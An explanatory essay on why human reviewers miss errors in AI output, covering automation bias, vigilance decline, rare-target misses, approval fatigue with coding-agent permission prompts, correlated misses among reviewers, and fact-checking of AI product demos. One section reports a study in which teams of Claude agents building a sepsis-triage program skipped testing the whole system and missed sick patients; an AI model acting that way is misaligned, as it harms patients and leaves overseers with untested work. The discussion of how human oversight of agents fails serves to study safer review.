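People can also rely on automation too little. Researchers call this *disuse*, and according to Liu and Gao, false alarms are a common cause. If a fact-checking tool flagged dozens of true sentences in every launch script, staff might start dismissing even its correct warnings. In experiments on how people come to trust an aid, its failures affected them more than its successes did. So an accurate system may lose its users' trust after a few mistakes, even when they would do better to keep following it.

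People also rely on AI more in some situations than in others. In interviews, several users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they looked more closely at important work, and one programmer explained that the tasks in the experiment "felt low stakes." Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate varied even more between defects. Participants fixed the one in the billing task 75 percent of the time and another only 8 percent of the time.

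### Would a vendor's own staff be more careful?

None of these experiments tested the employees who prepare AI demonstrations, and there are reasons to expect both more and less automation bias among them.

A vendor's staff know better than most people that their product makes mistakes, especially if they run the prompts and see the failed attempts. Seeing recent failures seems to help people catch errors. After the first three tasks in the coding study, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They did not check more often in the second half, but they aimed their checks better. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

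However, knowing in general that a machine can be wrong did not protect the students in the flight simulator, whom the researchers had warned, or the pilots, who knew that one message was not enough. The programmers who often delegated long tasks to AI were also no better at finding silent defects than those who rarely did, though skill in Python did help. Similarly, an engineer who understands how Bard generates text may know nothing about the history of exoplanet photography. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely too much on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

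The way vendors produce demonstrations may also weaken the benefit of having seen failures. Staff run the model until they get a good answer, so the last result they see before passing it on is an apparent success. In the coding study, one success apparently undid most of the extra care that followed a visible failure. The managers and lawyers who approve the finished piece may never have seen the failures, so the product may seem to them to have a perfect record, much like the simulated AI after its first ten mammograms.

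The importance of a launch should encourage people to check, but reminding them of their responsibility does not always work. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, telling people they were responsible for the final decision did not reduce their reliance on an AI tool. So an executive who says that everyone is accountable for accuracy may achieve less than one who asks a named employee to look up each fact.

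Automation bias could help explain the demonstrations in which a model made the error, particularly Bing's summary of Gap's accounts. Staff could have checked the summary by opening the company's report, but it appeared to come from that report, so checking may have seemed unnecessary. Automation bias does not explain the errors in the GPT-5 charts if, as Altman said, tired staff drew the bars themselves. It also does not explain the actions of the presenter in the Copilot advertisement, who did not follow the advice, though it could have affected the people who watched the footage afterward and approved it.

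## What happens to attention when errors are rare and outputs are many?

Automation bias depends on what a reviewer thinks of the machine, but attention can also slip for reasons unrelated to who or what produced the work. People often lump these reasons together as fatigue. The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection during long periods of watching for rare events. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, such as a request that has always turned out to be harmless. A break may cure a vigilance decrement, but it doesn't remove the causes of the other two, since errors remain rare and requests remain routine.

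### Watching a clock for two hours

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report its rare double steps. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive.

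*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research since Mackworth published his first results in 1948. In his experiments, detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what changes in the watcher. Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else, from their *criterion*, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a target. Sensitivity, or d′, equals z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve.

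Suppose a reviewer's detection rate falls from 80 to 60 percent over an afternoon. If the false-alarm rate also falls, from 10 to 3 percent, d′ stays at about 2.1, and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to flag anything. If false alarms stay at 10 percent, d′ drops to about 1.5, and the reviewer has become worse at telling errors from correct text.

Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that people become more reluctant to report targets as a watch goes on. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is less clear. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found such losses in many kinds of tasks, but critics reply that many tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start. The false-alarm rate then can hardly fall any further, so growing reluctance can look like a loss of sensitivity.

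A written sentence stays on the page, unlike Mackworth's double step, which was over in a moment. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal remains in view. Someone reading a launch script is therefore in a better position than a radar operator. Someone approving a demonstration by watching the finished video is more like the operator, because each answer disappears after a few seconds.

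### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, for which they repeated the experiment in modified form.

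Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a setting where half the cases had cancer. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but 12 percent of the same cancers in the later review. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

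Some reluctance to report rare targets is sensible. If a share p of items contain a target, a searcher makes the fewest mistakes by reporting one only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. That threshold is 1 when half the items contain a target and 99 when 1 percent do.

If a miss is C times as harmful as a false alarm, the searcher should divide the threshold by C. For a launch team, a miss is usually far more harmful. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold for a 1 percent error rate returns to 1. A reviewer on such a team who objects only when nearly certain is setting the threshold far too high.

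### Haste, caution or a wandering mind?

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that searchers often see the target, but only after they have pressed the "absent" key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among up to 18 objects, and let half of the participants reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
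|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

After corrections, the remaining differences between the three rates were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were slips of action, or hasty keypresses. They doubted that such slips would matter much in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But Evans and colleagues later found a large effect there, so these slips cannot be the whole explanation.

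Attempts to remove the effect also suggest a deeper cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, and these also produced more false alarms.

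A newer explanation is that people get bored and think about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Accuracy was lower when people's minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, knowing how common the targets were added little to their predictions of accuracy.

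However, Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because their competing statistical models often fitted the data almost equally well. The study also relied on people's own reports of mind wandering, and asking for these so often may have brought their attention back to the task.

These experiments all used pictures or symbols rather than prose, but *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) argues that missed typos and missed search targets result from the same limits on attention. It also describes an experiment in which people searched at the same time for specific objects, such as one particular shoe, and broad categories, such as any animal. They missed many more of the targets from the broad categories. A reviewer told to look for "anything wrong" in an AI's answer is searching for an even broader category.

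### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses software projects to study how people's checking shifts as they review more AI output. It analyzes 11,429 human reviews of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a program, submitted by AI coding agents. In each review, a person approved the pull request, asked for changes or left comments. The reviews span about seven months of 2025 and come from 400 people who had each completed at least ten. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and combined the results.

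| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22 percent. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and 20 percent did not change. Even at the end, most reviews did not result in approval.

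Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general by collecting 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of the agents' work and 37.8 percent of people's. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents. If reviewers had become more lenient toward all code, both rates would have risen.

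This comparison uses monthly totals rather than tracking individual reviewers, because only 26 reviewers had reviewed agents' work often enough in both periods. It cannot distinguish reviewers who had stopped looking carefully at the agents' code from those who had noticed that the code was getting better.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025, and if the code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. They had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the date did. Improvements from updates should follow the date instead. However, each reviewer's experience increases over time, and half the reviewers had completed no more than about 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

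The researchers favor habituation mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (ρ = −0.56, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve, so comments would also decline if the code really were better.

A growing backlog might also lead people to approve more, without any habituation. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think requests were probably waiting longer in a queue, not that reviewers were reading more slowly. Counting the bugs later found in the approved code would help decide between backlog and habituation.

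### When an agent asks permission

Some coding agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how frequent requests can lead to "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its Claude Code agent approved 97 percent of requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93 percent.

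A high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9 percent of all requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, and takes this to suggest that they examine plans more closely. But people may also reject a plan because they want something different, a reason that seldom applies to a single routine command.

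An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

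Habituation could explain that decline, but so could a vigilance decrement, since people who had seen more requests had usually been working longer. The single dangerous request was also rare. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so most of the problem was present from the start. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

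Mitchell and colleagues also note that it is difficult for people who use an agent to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of its steps is safe. A launch team faces a similar conflict when the people who want an impressive demonstration must also look for reasons to reject it.

### How much of this applies to a demonstration?

Reading Bard's three short answers is too little work to cause a vigilance decrement. The prevalence effect also poorly explains the errors in Bing's summary of Gap's accounts, because most of the lines Brereton checked were wrong or unsupported.

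However, a reviewer who has approved dozens of accurate answers in the weeks before a launch may expect the next one to be accurate too. Some launches also involve a lot of material, such as Google's 50 Super Bowl advertisements or the tables of scores in OpenAI's post about GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who checked all of either would have been looking for a few errors among many correct items, though neither company has said whether one person did.

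Launch teams may see the same few outputs many times. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing an error at each viewing, and the viewings are independent, the chance of missing it all three times in three viewings is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Viewings seem nearly independent in simple letter searches. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier findings that missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display.

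Some targets are hard to see even on a second look. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people missed the same target at both viewings in 12.8 percent of certain displays, compared with 6.8 percent expected by chance. Repeated viewing can help even less with factual errors. Rehearsing a demonstration three times gives people three chances to notice a misdrawn bar on a chart, but someone who doesn't know which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system still won't recognize a wrong answer on the third viewing.

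Writers often say they cannot see their own mistakes. In an experiment published in 1993, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and looked for errors 20 minutes later. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other students. But they found more errors in another student's essay if they had first studied a correct version of it. A second experiment, with a two-week gap, suggested that people miss errors in their own writing because they are extremely familiar with it, not because they wrote it.

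Newer experiments make the effect look less certain. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* reports one experiment that found no disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing. Another, in which participants also studied their text, found only a weak and statistically insignificant disadvantage. In both, people detected wrong words less often than misspellings. Language models rarely misspell, so their errors are mostly of the kind that proofreaders find harder to detect.

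These results suggest that familiarity helps when a person has learned the correct version. Launch staff who rehearse an answer containing an error become familiar with the wrong version, and repetition tends to make a statement seem truer. Someone who wrote down the right answer before running the model would be like the students who studied a correct essay first.

**Late-night work.** The tiredness Altman mentioned among staff can affect even short tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe a reaction-time test in which people respond as soon as a timer appears. Sleep loss has moderate to large effects on performance, even when the test lasts only three minutes. Comparing a chart with its data is a very different task, but the result suggests that a tired person can still have lapses during a short check.

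### Why better models may leave errors that are harder to catch

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

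The table below applies those two detection rates to two hypothetical models, one wrong in 2 percent of its outputs and the other in 0.1 percent. It also assumes that reviewers wrongly object to 3 percent of correct outputs.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Model wrong 2% of the time | Model wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 184 | 2.7 |
| Errors published | 16 | 7.3 |
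| False alarms | 294 | about 300 |
| Share of objections that are right | 38% | about 1% |

The better model makes one-twentieth as many errors, but the number published falls only by about half. If reviewers had still caught 92 percent, fewer than one error would have been published. The game is only a rough guide, because players were looking for many kinds of items and some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognize. But its results suggest that a type of error can be hard to catch because it is rare, even if reviewers regularly find other types.

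Better models are still an improvement in this example, since fewer errors reach the public. Likewise, searchers in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment missed about 35 targets per 1,000 displays when targets were common and only 3 when they were rare, because there were so few to miss.

But the reviewer's job becomes less rewarding. A reviewer finds an error about once in every 54 outputs with the weaker model, but only about once in every 3,700 with the better one. That leaves little chance to learn what the errors look like unless someone inserts known ones. About 99 of every 100 objections are mistaken, so a reviewer has good reason to become reluctant to object, and a manager may reasonably ask whether the review is worth its cost.

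As errors become rarer, those that remain may also be harder for reviewers to recognize. If training removes garbled sentences more easily than plausible mistakes, the plausible mistakes will make up a growing share of the errors left, as they did in the earlier example of 100 drafts.

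## Why can several reviewers miss the same error?

If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors independently, only 2.7 percent of errors would get past all three. The same would be true of one person in three independent viewings. Reviewers are independent if each is no more likely to miss an error that another reviewer missed than any other error.

Reviewers can miss the same errors because they share a blind spot, source or assumption. These are called correlated misses. Suppose 20 percent of errors are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because nobody on the team knows the subject, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5 percent of the rest. Each then misses 30 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), and about 20 percent get past all three (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³).

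| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 20% of errors are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

A vendor that tested its reviewers one at a time could not tell these two teams apart, because everyone on both would find 70 percent of the errors. Comparing reviewers' lists would not expose the problem either. Suppose a script contains 100 errors and two reviewers from the second team find 70 each, with about 61 on both lists. The second reviewer has found about 88 percent of the errors the first one found, so a manager might assume that this reviewer finds 88 percent of all errors and that the script contains about 80, which leaves out the 20 invisible errors. For the independent team, the same method would give the right total of 100.

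Adding reviewers of the same kind barely helps the second team, but if a specialist who misses 12.5 percent of every type of error replaced one of the three, the share of errors missed by all three would drop from 20.2 to about 2.7 percent. Differences in knowledge also partly explain why a large public finds errors that a small team misses. But expertise doesn't help if everyone relies on the same false source.

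### Looking for one thing and missing another

People with the same instructions tend to overlook the same things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

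Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, a failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. Even if their misses were independent, three radiologists would all overlook the gorilla about 58 percent of the time.

The gorilla experiment may exaggerate how often people miss realistic faults, because radiologists don't expect a gorilla in a scan and this one was dark, whereas nodules look bright. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on the subject, some of which used medically important surprises, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image can be less likely to notice others. Someone who has just corrected a caption might likewise be less alert to a false date beside it.

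What reviewers are asked to look for can matter more than how many reviewers there are. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to check a colleague's work. Nurses detected 15 percent of wrong-patient errors without a prompt on the checklist to verify the patient's identity, and 80 percent with one. At the lower rate, it would take ten independent nurses without the prompt to match one nurse with it.

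Reviewers with different jobs can still leave the same gap if none of those jobs includes checking facts.

### Experts who read the same paper

Academic peer review is a harder test of the idea that more readers catch more errors, because a paper usually has several reviewers and they are specialists. Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted errors in medical manuscripts and sent the manuscripts to journal reviewers, who on average missed most of the errors. Many of the errors concerned how a study was designed or interpreted, which reviewers are supposed to judge, so being asked to check too little doesn't explain the misses well.

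Several reviewers may miss an invented reference because none of them checks whether it exists. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that were probably AI hallucinations. Any reviewer could have searched for the titles, but reviewers concentrate on a paper's argument and experiments, and may assume that the authors have read the works they cite.

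The estimate leaves out the papers that reviewers rejected, so it is not a detection rate. If reviewers rejected many other papers for invented references, they were more careful than the estimate suggests.

Lack of time can also affect every reviewer at once. Naito describes evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Peer reviewers also have more to read, since researchers who adopted language models produced 24 to 89 percent more preprints, depending on their field and background. A second reviewer who is just as rushed as the first will probably skip the same slow checks, such as looking up references.

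### When someone else is also checking

People may also put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call *social loafing*. This lets more errors through even if the reviewers share no blind spot. If three independent reviewers each go from missing 30 percent of errors to missing 50 percent, the share that all three miss rises from 2.7 to 12.5 percent. But the presence of others sometimes makes people work harder, especially on simple and familiar tasks, so the effect of adding a reviewer is hard to predict without an experiment.

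Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals do. According to Skitka's NASA report on the experiment, 48 students used a flight simulator alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student operated the joystick and buttons, while the other helped watch the gauges and map and solved multiplication problems.

The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals on either measure. Averaged across pairs and individuals, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If two people had each independently accepted 54 percent of the wrong instructions, and either could have stopped the other, a pair would have followed fewer than two of the six. The pairs may have relaxed, or the arithmetic may have kept the second person too busy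 to help, but the researchers did not record how often each person looked at the gauges.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured effort directly by having 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of the three tasks they did simultaneously was to verify an automated system's decisions by opening the underlying data. People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 decisions, while those who believed they shared the task with a partner checked only about 85. Pairs covered 125 decisions, counting every decision that at least one partner checked, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as many decisions as people working alone, and had chosen which ones to check independently, they would have covered about 137.

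The automated system in that experiment never failed, so there were no errors to miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who worked in pairs and expected only the team's result to count each found 25 percent fewer failures than people who worked alone, and together the pairs did no better than one person. When people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, each checked about as well as someone working alone, and together the pairs did better than one person.

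A reviewer's effort also depends on how much they trust the previous reviewer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but made a full effort when the first reviewer was less reliable.

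### Checking after a robot

The first checker can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw boards with the defects already marked, apparently by an industrial robot but actually by the researchers. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five defects.

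Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for those who followed the robot. Both groups spent about the same time on each picture, uncovered about the same area with a tool that sharpened the blurred image, and rated their own effort similarly high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla. A vendor that logged how long its staff spent on each AI answer might therefore not detect the problem.

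Students working with the robot still found far more defects than students working alone, about 98 percent compared with about 80 percent. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and students added 3.3 on average. But students caught a smaller share of the defects the robot missed than the solo results would have suggested.

### When a second look works

Cymek's 2024 experiments had more encouraging results for pairs of people. Participants searched noisy images, modeled on mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar letters. In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would together have found about 64 percent, so the pairs showed no sign of reduced effort.

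In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. But in the last quarter of the session, when the marks stopped appearing, pairs found 67 percent of targets and solo inspectors found 36 percent. False alarms were also nearly twice as common for pairs as for solo inspectors in the first experiment, and almost three times as common in the second.

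These pairs may have done better than those in the chemical plant because they had only one task. Their targets were also the kind that a second look can catch. Everyone knew what an E looks like, so most misses probably came from haste or looking in the wrong place, which vary from person to person. When nobody knows the relevant fact, adding a second reviewer helps no more than having the first one look again.

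### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and found insufficient evidence that it lowers error rates. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from *primed* ones, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

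That distinction may explain much of the disappointing record. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in a Sydney hospital.

| Hospital policy on the drug | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 72 | 71 |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 |

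The hospital's policy required independent checks, but nurses did them for only 1 percent of the doses that needed one. For more than 92 percent, they did a primed check instead. A second nurse who has just heard the name of the drug may see what they expect and repeat the first nurse's mistake. There were too few independent checks to show whether they would have worked better. The better result for optional checks is also hard to interpret, because nurses chose when to ask for one and may have been more careful in other ways on those occasions.

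Randomized trials have found benefits from double checks. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarizes a simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which two nurses identified more errors than one, although many errors still got through. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* adds that the advantage was clearer for a simple error, a wrong vial, than for an error that took more work to recognize, a wrong dose that nurses had to calculate from the patient's weight.

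In a trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, physicians who systematically cross-checked each other's cases reduced adverse events by 40 percent, according to AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments*. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, note that most of the reduction was in near misses, errors that could have harmed a patient but did not. The evidence that cross-checking prevented actual harm is therefore weaker than the 40 percent figure suggests. The researchers, quoted by AJMC, point out that one physician often manages an emergency patient alone, while several doctors may discuss a patient elsewhere in a hospital. A second opinion probably adds more when doctors have not already discussed the case.

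Even when two people check, they may skip the faulty step or fail to recognize the fault. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that nurses had made before the double-check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but did not recognize the fault. In the other 15, the check apparently did not include that step. A clearer checklist might have helped with those 15, but catching the other 14 required someone who could recognize the mistake.

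### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also check less when they work in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had five of Anthropic's Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could meet both goals with the data provided. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

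Programs built by teams generally caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for each of the next two, and 5 points or less for the other two.

The researchers examined whether anyone in each run had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviors, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. Another Claude model classified the behaviors, and it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation from the records. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, the same behaviors explained the gap much less clearly.

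Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the finished program and able to change any part of it.

Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility, but they note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites others' work without permission can cause other problems. The division of work was partly at fault, since each coding agent had its own module and nobody was assigned to test the whole.

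Launch teams divide their work too. The researchers who calculate OpenAI's test scores may assume that the central publishing team will notice a strange number, while the publishing team assumes that the researchers have already checked it.

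## Would looking the fact up have caught it?

Looking up the facts would have exposed nearly all of the wrong answers in the demonstrations, usually within minutes. But the reviewer would have had to look in the right place. For the telescope and Gouda errors, a quick search could have seemed to confirm the mistake.

| Check needed | Errors it would have exposed | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with a document at hand | Bing's figures for Gap and Lululemon; its vacuum drawbacks; the GPT-5 bars | Minutes, and no special knowledge |
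| Make a search or a phone call | Bard's telescope; the AI Pin's eclipse and almonds; SearchGPT's festival; Bing's "unreviewed" bars | Minutes, and a careful reading of the result |
| Ask someone who knows the field | The Gouda statistic | Time to find and consult an expert |
| Try the advice | Copilot's text size; Gemini's film-camera tip | Seconds for the setting; a spare roll of film for the camera |

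Some errors fit more than one row. An astronomer could have corrected Bard's error without looking it up, and an experienced film photographer could have rejected Gemini's tip without testing it on a roll of film.

### The right numbers were in the document

The Gap figures were the easiest to check, because Bing was summarizing a press release that contained them. The release, published that November, opens with bullet points that include both reported and adjusted figures for gross margin, operating margin and earnings per share (Gap Inc., 2022).

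A reviewer could have searched the release for each number in Bing's answer. That would have exposed the wrong operating margin and earnings per share in seconds, but not the mislabeled gross margin, because 37.4 percent does appear in the release. To catch that error, the reviewer would have had to notice the word "Reported" in front of the figure.

Even a careful checker can confuse such pairs. On dkb.blog, Brereton gave the adjusted fall in Gap's merchandise margin as 4.8 percentage points, but that is the reported fall, and the adjusted one is 3.7. Bing's figure of 3.7 was therefore correct if, as Brereton assumed, it was meant to be adjusted. In that case, three of the eight lines he checked were sound, not two. Brereton also cited a drop in sales that Gap had forecast for the fourth quarter only, whereas Bing had presented its growth figure as a full-year forecast, which the release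 does not contain.

### How the telescope error may have started

On September 1, 2022, five months before the Bard video, NASA (2022) announced the Webb telescope's first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The announcement begins with the words "For the first time" and describes how astronomers photographed such a planet with Webb. NASA meant that this was a first for Webb, but a hurried reader could take it to mean a first for any telescope, which is the false claim Bard made. The headline is clearer because the word "its" before "first-ever" limits the claim to Webb.

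The rest of the announcement rules out the false reading. NASA explains that astronomers discovered and photographed the planet in 2017 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Near the end, it adds that the Hubble Space Telescope had also taken direct images of exoplanets. The European Space Agency's *Webb takes its first exoplanet image* (2022) opens with almost the same sentence as NASA's announcement. In a subheading of *James Webb telescope captures its first-ever direct image of an exoplanet*, Live Science calls the planet the first to be photographed in infrared light, although by NASA's account the earlier images from Chile were also infrared.

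This wording may have misled Bard, but that is only an inference. The astronomer Macintosh suggested something similar at the time, but nobody has traced Bard's sentence to these pages or shown that a reviewer at Google read them. The inference is plausible because a model that picks probable words could easily combine "first," "Webb" and "image of a planet" and lose the small word that limits the claim.

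The wording of a search would have mattered too. Searching for Webb's first picture of such a planet would probably have turned up announcements that seemed to agree with Bard, while asking which telescope took the first picture, without naming Webb, would have been more likely to turn up the 2004 image.

### Many sources for Gouda, but no origin

Jerry Dischler of Google was right that several websites carried the Gouda statistic. McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* names Cheese.com and Wisconsin Cheese Mart's website among them, and notes that they did not cite an original source. The shop's owner said the number came from another website, according to WPR's *Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad*.

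A claim can have a source, in that someone has stated it before, and still be false. To know Gouda's share of world cheese consumption, someone would have to estimate how much cheese people eat in every country, and none of the known pages leads back to such an estimate.

How many authors obtained the statistic independently matters more than how many pages carry it. Suppose a true statistic is three times as likely as a false one to appear on a given page, and a checker starts with even odds that this one is true. Four independent pages would raise the odds to 3⁴, or 81 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If three of the pages copied the fourth, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The checker would see four matching search results in either case.

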